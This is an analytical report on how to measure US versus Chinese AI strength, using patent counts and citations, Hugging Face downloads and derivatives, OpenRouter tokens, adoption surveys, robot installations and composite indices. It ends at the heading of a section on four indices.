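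*Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, counts patent families for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Newly published families rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 37,800 in 2025. Inventors in China accounted for more than 43,000 of the 56,700 families published in 2024 and 2025, or about three-quarters. That was more than China's total for the previous decade, which The Star's *China is the runaway leader in generative AI patent applications* (2024) put at 38,200, six times the American total. American output is lower but growing faster, rising from about 1,200 families in 2023 to 4,400 in 2025.

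Only about 9 percent of the patent families published in 2025 were international, partly because Chinese applicants file mostly at home. Some recent families will become international later, because applicants often file first in their own country.

One company can also greatly change a country's total. Japan's annual output rose from about 400 patent families to 3,800 in two years, mainly because the technology investor SoftBank published nearly 3,000.

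Patent data are also delayed, because applications are usually published about 18 months after filing. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, new patent families for an older image-generating method still outnumbered those for large language models by 2,370 to 881. By 2025, language models were ahead by 14,100 to 5,200.

Counts of AI patent grants depend heavily on how analysts define an AI patent. Stanford HAI found about 131,000 AI grants worldwide in 2024, 74 percent of them Chinese and 12 percent American. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, counted 183,000 grants by the Chinese patent office and 48,000 by the American one in 2023. The two offices' combined total is nearly twice Stanford HAI's worldwide count for 2023.

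Fang and colleagues trained a language model to recognize AI patents because they considered the US patent office's classifier unreliable. That classifier had a precision of 40.5 percent (the share of patents it labeled as AI that really were) and a recall of 37.5 percent (the share of real AI patents it found). The new classifier has a precision of 97 percent and a recall of 91 percent. These rates come from hand-labeled examples, and if non-AI patents are more common in the full database than in that sample, a larger share of its AI labels will be wrong. The new classifier labels about one in five patents as AI in both countries, which seems high.

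China's lead in AI patents may not reflect a particular strength in AI. In 2023, China's patent office granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as the American one, but it also granted 3.9 times as many patents of all kinds. Chinese local governments have long subsidized patenting, and many universities have rewarded it in promotions, which gives people a reason to file in every field. The same ratio would appear if Chinese inventors were more productive in every field, so it doesn't measure how many patents exist only because of these rewards.

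Fang and colleagues found some evidence that the patents are useful. Chinese private companies cite patents from universities, state-owned companies and other non-market institutions more often than they cite patents from other private companies. If those institutions filed mainly to collect subsidies or promotions, private companies would have less reason to build on their work.

### Who cites whose patents

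A patent receives a forward citation when a later patent refers to it. Stanford HAI found that American AI patents received 51.9 percent of forward citations and Chinese ones 29.8 percent. About 19 percent of American patents had no citations after ten years, compared with 44 percent of Chinese ones.

Stanford HAI contrasts the American share of AI patent citations, 51.9 percent, with the American share of grants, 12.1 percent. The citations are to patents granted from 2010 to 2024, while the share of grants is for 2024 alone. In 2015, the American share of grants was 42.8 percent, and those older patents have had more time to collect citations. Combining these shares with China's therefore overstates the American advantage, giving almost 11 times as many citations per patent. Fang and colleagues counted about 660,000 American and 652,000 Chinese AI grants from 2010 to 2023, which would reduce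 the advantage per patent to about 1.7 to one. This is a rough comparison, because Stanford HAI and Fang and colleagues defined AI patents differently.

Even that advantage may not reflect better inventions. Inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, and American applicants must by law disclose relevant earlier work they know of, which tends to lengthen their reference lists. Suppose both countries had the same number of equally good patents, and 70 percent of each country's citations went to its own. If American patents listed 20 references each and Chinese ones five, American patents would get 62 percent of the citations. Their actual share of citations to the two countries' patents is 64 percent.

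Stanford HAI found that American patents often cite Chinese ones, while Chinese patents cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues concluded that Chinese inventors rely more on American work than Americans do on Chinese work. Differences in the number of references could also explain this apparent contradiction, since both findings can be right if American patents cite more work overall.

### Do the counts predict better models?

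ASPI says its measure of research concentration is a leading indicator of potential future dominance, not a measure of present technology. The history of Chinese AI partly supports this. China first led the world in AI research output in 2018, according to Yicai Global. Chinese models came much closer to the American frontier in the following years. But China also gained researchers, chips and experience in that period, so the papers may have contributed little to its models.

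Patent counts are a poor guide to which companies have the best models. On WIPO's list of the 25 largest owners of generative AI patent families, Ping An, a Chinese insurer, has 2,240 families, more than twice the 1,083 held by Google's parent company, Alphabet. State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, also has more than Alphabet. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't on the list. OpenAI had only 35 patent filings in late 2025 and seems to rely on secrecy and speed instead.

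Patents seem to have economic value. Fang and colleagues estimated this value from how a company's share price moved when its patents became public, and found that AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries. Patents of all kinds were worth more in the United States, partly because American companies and stock markets are larger. This method can't value patents held by universities or unlisted companies such as DeepSeek. It also measures what investors expect a patent to earn, not whether the invention raises productivity.

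## Downloads and adaptations of open-weight models

Downloads come closer than counts of papers and patents to showing whose technology developers choose, because those counts include work that nobody uses. Chinese open-weight models have led American ones in downloads since the summer of 2025, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen. Estimates of China's share of downloads range from 17 to 56 percent, and none includes the closed models that earn American companies most of their AI revenue.

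### What Hugging Face counts

Most of these figures come from Hugging Face. According to its *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for particular files, usually a small settings file called config.json, so that a model split into many files isn't counted once per file. It also counts requests that only ask for information about the file. A test program that requests the file every hour can therefore add 24 downloads a day, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds one.

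The site also counts one download per file when a user copies a whole collection of compressed versions in the common GGUF format. *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post by yjernite for Hugging Face's research-data group, lists other sources of error, including spam, VPNs and copies already stored on a user's machine.

A derivative is a model made by changing another one. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, and merging combines the parameters of two or more models. Quantization compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it can run on devices such as a laptop.

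Analysts trace a model's ancestry through a "base_model" tag that names its parent. For example, if a developer fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on Brazilian law and a volunteer then compresses the result, the compressed model's tag names the legal model, whose tag names Qwen3-8B. An analyst can credit downloads of the compressed model to the volunteer or to Alibaba, and they count toward China's total only if credited to Alibaba. A merged model can have parents from both countries, and if a tag is missing, analysts can't use the tags to trace the model any further back.

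### Four estimates of China's share

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They used Hugging Face's internal logs, which let them count at most one download per user per day. They excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. For the most popular models, they hired annotators to fill in missing details, such as which model each was built from.

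*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models, excluding image generators and the small models that search engines use. Lambert and Brand couldn't remove repeat downloads by the same user, but they filtered unusual spikes out of the data from before July 2025.

| Source | Downloads counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models of all kinds created in the year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
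| Hugging Face (2026) | Past year, as of March 2026 | 41% | Not given |
| Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) | Recently uploaded models, 2025 | Over 45% | Not given |
| Lambert and Brand | Leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

China's share in the first row is low partly because 58 percent of those downloads went to models from individuals and online groups that Longpre and colleagues didn't assign to any country. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models received over 22 percent of all downloads. Lambert and Brand counted only models from established developers, so almost every download in their data is assigned to a country.

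In Lambert and Brand's data, downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion a year later, while downloads of American models rose from 177 million to 723 million. Qwen had 942 million downloads, more than four-fifths of the Chinese total and about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

But repeat downloads may account for much of Qwen's lead over other Chinese models. Lambert and Brand counted 325 million Qwen downloads by September 2025, but only 128 million DeepSeek downloads by January 2026. Longpre and colleagues, who removed most repeat downloads, found that DeepSeek had 9.6 percent of recent downloads and Qwen had 4.6 percent.

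Alibaba's own figure is much higher. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported the company's claim of more than 3 billion downloads in six months, alongside Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's claim averages more than 500 million downloads a month, over three times what Lambert and Brand recorded for Qwen in February. Alibaba may have counted more models or other download sites, so its figure isn't comparable with the two from Hugging Face.

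Qwen also leads in derivatives. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which counted 151,448 models based on Qwen, 82,506 based on Google's models and about 32,000 based on Llama. These counts, too, depend on which models qualify. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the Qwen name.

Many derivatives are only compressed copies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, 54 of them published by Alibaba's team. Lambert and Brand excluded such copies, along with derivatives that had five downloads or fewer. Even without them, Qwen was the base for 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, so compressed copies don't explain its lead.

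### Small models dominate the totals

Most downloads are of models far below the frontier. According to The AI Wire, models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and models with over 100 billion account for 1 percent. One small model used for searching text was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. Some downloads involve no real use. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running models, kept downloading OPT-125M, a tiny model that hardly anyone uses.

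Lambert and Brand list the ten most-downloaded language models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026. Adding up the downloads by country shows where China's lead comes from.

| Parameters | Chinese models (millions of downloads) | American models (millions of downloads) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 186 | 100 |
| 1–5 billion | 681 | 163 |
| 7–9 billion | 292 | 268 |
| 10–50 billion | 136 | 119 |
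| 50–100 billion | 39 | 48 |
| 100–250 billion | 20 | 38 |
| Over 250 billion | 95 | 25 |

About three-quarters of China's overall lead in downloads comes from models with 1 to 5 billion parameters. American models led between 50 and 250 billion parameters because of Llama and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had 38 million downloads. Among the largest models, DeepSeek's R1 had 25 million downloads and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 12 million. These large models matter for competition at the frontier but hardly affect the national totals.

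To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand created the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = D / C₁₀,

where D is a model's downloads a given number of days after release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest figure for models in the same size class at the same age. A score above 1 means that the model is doing better than that benchmark. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b scored 20. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60 days. Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. On this measure, newer American models are doing much better than the cumulative totals suggest. However, there are few competing models between 100 and 250 billion parameters, where both American models belong, so high scores are easier to get there.

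Hugging Face's download counts also miss many Chinese users, who can download models from Alibaba's site ModelScope. Including ModelScope downloads would increase China's total but show little about its influence abroad. Even on Hugging Face, a Chinese model's downloads may come from China, and Hugging Face finds that people mostly use models developed in their own region.

### What people run

Routing services come closer to measuring use. OpenRouter, the best known, lets customers send requests to many companies' models through one account and counts the tokens each model processes. Among the ten most-used open models each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Meta's share fell from 37 percent to zero in the first seven months of 2025. Shares can change even faster. A model that Xiaomi released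 in December had 27 percent of tokens by January.

In the summer of 2026, *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) reported that the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and that Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. That ranking included closed models, but OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Longpre and colleagues decided not to use OpenRouter's data because the data favor models that are hard to get elsewhere. A company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in the data. Counting tokens also favors cheap models, because customers can afford to use them heavily. In June, the web-hosting company Vercel sent nearly a third of the AI requests it handled to open models from all countries combined.

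Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models have 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. China has a large share of open-model use, but if this estimate is right, open models are a small part of the overall market.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, combined OpenRouter data with a survey of about 1,400 developers in its September 2026 report on open-source AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found that the best open model cost 30 percent as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored only two points lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which helps explain why developers choose open models. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. The report's traffic data also come from OpenRouter, so they can't independently confirm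 OpenRouter's rankings.

Neither downloads nor routing data measure how much customers use an open model that a company runs inside its own product. In March 2026, the American coding company Cursor announced its Composer 2 model without naming the model underneath. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026) reports that within 24 hours a developer had found an identifier beginning with "kimi-k2p5" in its logs. Cursor was earning about $167 million a month at the time. All of its customers' use of Kimi K2.5 could appear on Hugging Face as a single download.

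### Do downloads bring influence?

Some argue that widely used models gain influence because people build on what they know. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls that when Llama was the best open model, researchers in both countries experimented on it, and their results shaped later models. Researchers now mostly use Qwen. theCUBE Research argues that a model family that covers every size can become a standard because developers can keep using it when they move from a laptop to a data center.

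The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that when developers publish weights but not data or code, their decisions become defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Censorship could spread this way. If a developer trained a model to avoid subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, models adapted from it might avoid them too, and users might not know which model theirs was based on.

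Anyone with the weights can retrain the model, and developers do switch. The share of new derivatives built on Meta's models fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026, so a dominant position among open models can disappear in 18 months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that American models will slowly regain ground from early 2027. But Lambert notes that many companies install a model that is good enough and never replace it, so they may switch more slowly than these figures suggest.

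Customers also depend less on the supplier of an open-weight model than on the supplier of a closed one. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide for 18 days. Wang thinks fear of losing access, or of sudden price increases, has pushed companies such as Cursor, Thomson Reuters and the legal AI company Harvey toward Chinese open models. Alibaba can't switch off a copy that a customer already has, so its leverage comes from deciding whether to publish the next version, and on what terms.

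Chinese developers have so far earned little from this popularity. When Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users because it lacked computing power, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Cloud companies with spare chips could earn money by running the model instead. The case that popular models bring influence is therefore strongest for research habits and technical standards, and weak for money or political pressure.

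### Are Chinese developers closing their models?

In 2025, Chinese developers were releasing more of their models openly. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how Baidu and Moonshot moved from mostly closed models to open releases. The signs since then are mixed. Alibaba kept its Qwen 3.6 Max preview closed in April 2026. But when it launched the larger Qwen3.8-Max in August, it promised to publish the weights within about a week, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

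Some Chinese developers have begun to restrict commercial use of their open-weight models. Zhou Yixiao (2026), in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了*, explains that a company that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have total revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months. Revenue from other products counts, so a large cloud company would need an agreement however little it earned from K3. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt. Qwen3.8-Max has similar restrictions, but Alibaba released a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, under a permissive license. DeepSeek put no such conditions on V4 Pro and instead raised the price of its own service at peak hours.

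Moonshot has discussed taking up to 30 percent of the revenue that Microsoft, DigitalOcean and others earn from its models, but Zhou found no sign of significant income yet. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese developers to seek such fees (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). If the fees don't bring in enough, developers will have more reason to withhold their best models. Interconnects expects Chinese developers to run into funding problems before their American rivals do.

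If every Chinese developer stopped publishing models with over 100 billion parameters, China would lose only a small part of its downloads, and its older models would continue to be downloaded for years. China's lead in downloads could eventually disappear if Alibaba alone stopped publishing small Qwen models, even though the country's best models would be as capable as before. A closed Chinese model would drop out of the OpenRouter figures for open models, even if customers used it just as much.

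## Comparing how widely AI is used in the two economies

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people and businesses in each country use AI, or how much they benefit from it. Microsoft estimates that working-age Americans are almost twice as likely as working-age Chinese to use generative AI. Yet by official Chinese figures, more than half of China's population are users, and Chinese factories install over eight times as many industrial robots as American factories do. Whether China leads in applying AI, as many analysts believe, depends heavily on what counts as use.

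### From access to changed output

Suppose all 1,000 workers in a factory have phones that can run a chatbot, 600 have tried one in the past year, and 200 use one every week. Only 20, who inspect parts with an AI camera system, do better work because of AI. An analyst could truthfully report that 100, 60, 20 or 2 percent of the workers use AI, depending on whether "use" means access, occasional use, regular use or use that changes output.

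AI's effect on economic growth depends on how much it changes output, which is harder to measure than how widely it is used. Some of the best data come from programming. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), uploads of code to GitHub, its software-sharing site, rose 78 percent in a year. Monthly code changes associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months. But more code doesn't always mean more useful software, and Microsoft gives no separate totals for the United States and China.

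### Why business surveys disagree

The US Census Bureau finds that about a quarter of American businesses use AI. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that 88 percent of organizations use it, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by the consulting firm McKinsey that 78 percent of companies used AI in at least one business function.

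Much of the difference probably comes from sampling. The Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes and counts a small shop the same as a national chain, and most American businesses are small. Consultancies tend to survey managers at larger companies, often in many countries. Suppose that 95 percent of businesses are small, and that 22 percent of small businesses and 88 percent of large ones use AI. A survey of all businesses would find that about 25 percent use AI, and a survey of only the large ones would find 88 percent. If the large businesses employ half of all workers, then 55 percent of workers in this same economy have an employer that uses AI.

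The wording of the question widens the gap. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, so a company that ran a trial in the spring and dropped it doesn't count in the autumn. McKinsey's measure counts a bank with 50,000 employees as a user even if only its marketing team uses AI. People interested in AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

No survey like the Census Bureau's covers both countries. The AI Index reports that China and Europe had the largest increases in generative AI use across business functions in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. But a country that started from a low level can still be behind after a large increase.

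### How Microsoft estimates the share of people using AI

The AI Index figure of 28.3 percent for the United States matches Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025, so an analyst who cites both is citing one measurement twice. Misra and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, start with Windows computers whose owners share diagnostic data with the company. They find what share of these people visited any of 19 AI services and then scale the result up to the whole working-age population:

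AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor.

If 40 percent of a country's Windows users visit an AI service and half of its working-age people have a computer, the method estimates that 20 percent of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones generate as much web traffic as computers, it adds 20 percentage points for phones. It then subtracts 4 percentage points (20 percent of 20 percent) so that people who use both aren't counted twice, which gives 36 percent. In practice, the computer factor is an index that compares countries by computers per person, not a true share of the population.

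Microsoft's method leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of computer activity in a month. This threshold counts all computer activity, not only AI use, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out. Microsoft is therefore measuring something closer to occasional than regular use. The method also misses AI features inside other software, such as office programs, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

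The estimates are much less reliable for China than for the United States. Microsoft's data come mainly from computers, so the Chinese figure depends heavily on the assumption that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their internet use. The 19 services include DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of China's most heavily used chatbots. Including ChatGPT does little to make up for that omission, because more than 90 percent of Chinese users prefer domestic models, according to China Daily's *Generative AI users in China reach 515 million by June 2025* (2025).

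Misra and colleagues warn that their data for parts of China are limited. For countries where unusually few users share data, they move the estimate toward the world average. If 40 percent of a country's Windows users visited AI services, compared with 15 percent worldwide, and its sharing rate were half the average, their estimate would be 27.5 percent. They apply this adjustment mainly to parts of Europe, but it would lower the Chinese figure if China's sharing rate were low and its AI use above average.

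### Chinese user counts

The government-backed China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) reports far more AI users than Microsoft does. The latest American figure comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | United States, ages 15–64 (Microsoft) | China, ages 15–64 (Microsoft) | China, whole population (CNNIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% | 36.5% |
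| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 16.3% | 42.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | – | Over 50% |

Microsoft's figure for the second half of 2025 implies about 160 million Chinese users, while CNNIC counted 602 million that December. CNNIC includes children and older people, but they can't account for a difference of more than 400 million. In Microsoft's table for early 2026, China ranks about 69th, level with Guatemala and Peru and behind India. That ranking is hard to believe, since tens of millions of people in China had downloaded chatbots, and it probably reflects the missing data.

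Misra and colleagues also found that China's share rose from 8 to 20 percent after DeepSeek released R1. Microsoft's later figures are lower, although CNNIC counted 87 million more users in the second half of 2025. The figures may differ because people moved from DeepSeek, which Microsoft tracks, to Doubao, which it did not track.

CNNIC's figures have weaknesses too. The latest count of more than 700 million users is an estimate, according to 王's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026), and it doesn't separate daily users from people who rarely open a chatbot. Data on how people use AI is more useful. 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026) reports that 76 percent of users ask it questions, while 32.5 percent use it for work summaries, meeting notes or presentations. The second group is about 230 million people, or roughly one in six people in China.

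The United States and China may have been level in occasional use of AI in late 2025. China Innovation Watch (2026) concluded that the United States led, based on an American figure of 54.6 percent and CNNIC's figure of 42.8 percent for China. But CNNIC divides the number of users by the whole population, while the American figure seems to come from a survey of working-age adults. China has about 975 million people aged 15 to 64. If nine-tenths of its 602 million users were in that group, the Chinese share would be about 56 percent.

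### What token totals measure

China also publishes national totals of the tokens that models process. Fortune (2026) reported that Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, has called tokens "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand". According to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025), daily use rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion in June 2025. It reached 100 trillion by the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026 (CnTechPost, *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth*, 2026).

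*激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (观察者网, 2026) gives two totals for June 2026, 175 trillion tokens a day from official monitoring and 500 trillion from a broader estimate. The official figures show a rise of 25 percent from March to June. Comparing the official March total with the broader June estimate would make it look as if use had more than tripled.

The coverage of the official total is also unclear. In March, ByteDance's Doubao alone processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day, according to CGTN (2026). If the national total of 140 trillion included all of these, China's other AI services combined would have processed only about 20 trillion. More likely, ByteDance and the government count differently. Reported figures also cover different periods. China Telecom reported more than 120 trillion tokens too, but for the whole month of October (杨 (2026), in *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*),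 which is less than 4 trillion a day.

Token totals are a poor guide to how many people use AI. A simple question and answer takes about 1,000 tokens, while a coding agent that runs all day takes about 7 million. Dividing 175 trillion daily tokens among 700 million users gives 250,000 each, enough for about 250 simple questions. Most of the tokens must therefore come from agents, business systems and other heavy uses. Agents reread the same material as they work, so a badly designed agent uses more tokens than an efficient one to get the same result.

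The United States has no comparable official total. Some writers, including Yang in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, use OpenRouter's data instead. Those data compare models by their developer's country, so an American programmer who uses Kimi adds to the Chinese total.

### Revenue and prices

Customers are more likely to pay for AI that is useful to them, so revenue can be a better sign of valuable use than a count of users. The United States is far ahead on this measure, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But those two companies sell worldwide, so their revenue also includes use in other countries.

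Low prices also reduce Chinese revenue without reducing use. China Innovation Watch estimates that running DeepSeek V3.2 costs about one twenty-fifth as much as running GPT-5.4 for large workloads. If Chinese companies together earned one-tenth of American revenue, they would process two and a half times as many paid tokens as American companies if they all charged one twenty-fifth of American prices, but only a tenth as many if prices were equal. Actual prices lie between these cases, with newer Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro much closer to American prices, so revenue alone doesn't establish which country uses more AI.

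China's official total for its "core AI industry" is much larger, at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $170 billion (GMT Eight's *Explosive Token Growth Signals New Stage for China's AI* (2026)). This total covers much more than access to models, so it isn't comparable with the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. It already exceeds the 1 trillion yuan goal that the 2017 plan set for 2030.

### Industrial robots

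China's clearest lead is in factory automation. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 34,200 in the United States, and its share of the world total rose from 51.1 percent in 2023 to 54 percent. These figures count new installations, so they measure the pace of investment better than the number of robots in use.

Robot counts are also an imperfect measure of AI use, because many industrial robots repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same joint, without modern AI. China also has several times as many factory workers as the United States, so its lead in robots per worker is much smaller than its lead in total robots. Still, the figures show that Chinese manufacturers can install complex machines on a large scale, which should help them use AI-controlled robots as those improve.

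Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. CNNIC expects Chinese companies to make more than 100,000 in 2026, but production figures don't show how many do useful work. The Chinese company AgiBot has made about 10,000, and China Innovation Watch reports that people operate around 100 of them remotely for up to 17 hours a day. In a small trial in the United States, Figure AI's robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months at a BMW factory.

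### The AI Plus program

In August 2025, China's State Council set targets for AI Plus, its program to spread AI through the economy and government. The council wants the adoption rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to people, companies or devices, which makes it hard to judge whether China is on course.

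If officials count people who use AI, they could meet the 2027 target through chatbots alone, even if factories and hospitals change very little. The adoption rate CNNIC reports has recently risen by about 7 percentage points every six months, and at that pace it would reach about 71 percent at the end of 2027.

Much of China's reported progress consists of policies and product launches. Ministries have issued supporting plans, and developers have released several AI models for farming, but neither shows that factories or farms are producing more. CNNIC's finding that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers used AI by June 2026 is better evidence of progress. But it covers only companies above an official size threshold, so it can't be compared directly with the American figure of about a quarter of all businesses.

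China's main economic planning agency cited data from the research firm IDC showing that AI use among industrial companies rose from 9.6 to 47.5 percent in a year. CNNIC's later figure is only a little over 30 percent, so the two organizations must have used different samples or definitions. Neither figure shows how many production lines use AI or whether defects and costs have fallen. The government could answer those questions by publishing results from the same factories before and after they adopted AI.

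### Ding's diffusion argument

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that long-run economic power depends more on spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy than on inventing them. These technologies, such as electricity and computing, are useful in many industries, but they take decades to raise productivity because companies have to reorganize their work and train people. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the science behind its chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the many ordinary engineers who brought machine tools and standardized production into American industries. Japan later led in consumer electronics and some chips but did not overtake the United States, which spread computing more widely.

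On this basis, Ding believes many analysts overestimate China. In a 2023 article, he compared indicators of innovation, such as research output, with indicators of diffusion, such as access to information technology. China ranked much higher on innovation than on diffusion, a gap he called a "diffusion deficit". He also pointed to Chinese companies' slow adoption of cloud computing and industrial software, and to how few Chinese universities could train AI engineers to a good basic standard. The Soviet Union similarly had strong research institutes but factories that were slow to adopt new methods.

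Recent growth in the number of users is some evidence against a Chinese deficit in AI use. CNNIC counted 249 million users at the end of 2024 and more than 700 million 18 months later. But consumer apps spread easily, because a person can start using a chatbot in minutes without training or new equipment. China also adopted mobile payments very quickly while its companies were slow to move to cloud computing. Ding's theory is mainly about productive use by businesses, which the user counts barely measure.

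The rise in factory use is a stronger challenge to Ding's view. If close to half of industrial companies had adopted AI within a year or two, China would be spreading it far faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. But IDC and CNNIC disagree, so that conclusion is premature. Large manufacturers are also the companies most likely to have engineers and digital records already, and Ding's theory depends on whether AI reaches the rest.

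Chinese companies have long spent much less on business software than American ones, which supports Ding's argument. A company that keeps its orders and stock on paper has little data for an AI agent to use. Chinese developers' low prices could make AI itself easier to afford, and cheap agents might let some companies skip older software altogether. But a low price per token doesn't reduce the cost of cleaning up data or retraining staff. Low prices also leave Chinese developers with less revenue than American ones to pay for engineers who help customers install AI.

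### Does China lead in application?

The common claim that America leads in models and China in application is only partly right. JPMorganChase describes Chinese strategy as centered on deployment at scale, but that doesn't show that China is ahead in using AI. China has more AI users and installs far more industrial robots, but its population and manufacturing sector are also much larger. Microsoft's data show a larger share of people using AI in the United States, while the official Chinese count, once adjusted for age, suggests the two countries may be about level.

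The United States ranks 24th for AI use in the AI Index and 21st in Microsoft's newer data, and China ranks much lower in the same table. Critics of American adoption often cite the US rank, which shows that Americans use AI less than people in Singapore or Norway. American use has grown steadily, from 26.3 to 33.0 percent in about a year.

China may well be ahead in applying AI to manufacturing, where its factories, suppliers and robot makers give it an advantage. The United States probably gets more value from AI in software and office work, where its companies already use more digital tools and spend more on them. Both judgments are tentative, because neither country publishes figures that connect AI use to output across a large sample of businesses. A survey asking matched companies in both countries which tasks they had changed and how much their costs had fallen would test these judgments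 far better than another count of users.

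## How composite national indices are built

Several organizations publish composite indices, which combine figures on investment, research, talent, computing, policy and use into a single score for each country. The four indices compared here all put the United States ahead of China, but by different margins. China's score is less than half of the American score in one index and almost nine-tenths of it in another. The indices draw on many of the same sources, so much of the difference comes from how their authors scale and weight the figures.

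### From raw figures to one score

To build an index, researchers choose indicators, such as private investment in AI, and collect figures for every country. Some figures are always missing. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) fills each gap with the median for that indicator across all countries. This may affect China, because about a tenth of the tool's 2023 index relied on data from LinkedIn, which covers China poorly. *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates missing figures from variables such as GDP and population. This assumes that a country's wealth or size is linked to its technology, an assumption an index ought to test.

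Dollars and papers can't be added together, so the authors next convert every indicator to a common range. The usual method is min-max scaling:

x = 100 × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min),

where v is a country's figure and v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest figures among all the countries. The leader gets 100 and the last country gets 0. In 2023, private AI investment was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. If the country with the least had almost none, China would score about 12.

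The last step is to give each indicator a weight and add up the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights sum to 1.

Most indices first combine indicators into groups called pillars and then combine the pillars. An invented example with two indicators shows how much the weights can matter.

| | Investment | Publications | Total with weights of 60/40 | Total with weights of 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
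| Country A | 100 | 60 | 84 | 72 |
| Country B | 40 | 100 | 64 | 82 |

Country A leads by 20 points in one version of the index and trails by 10 in the other, although nothing about either country has changed. The countries tie when investment has a weight of 40 percent.

### Four indices

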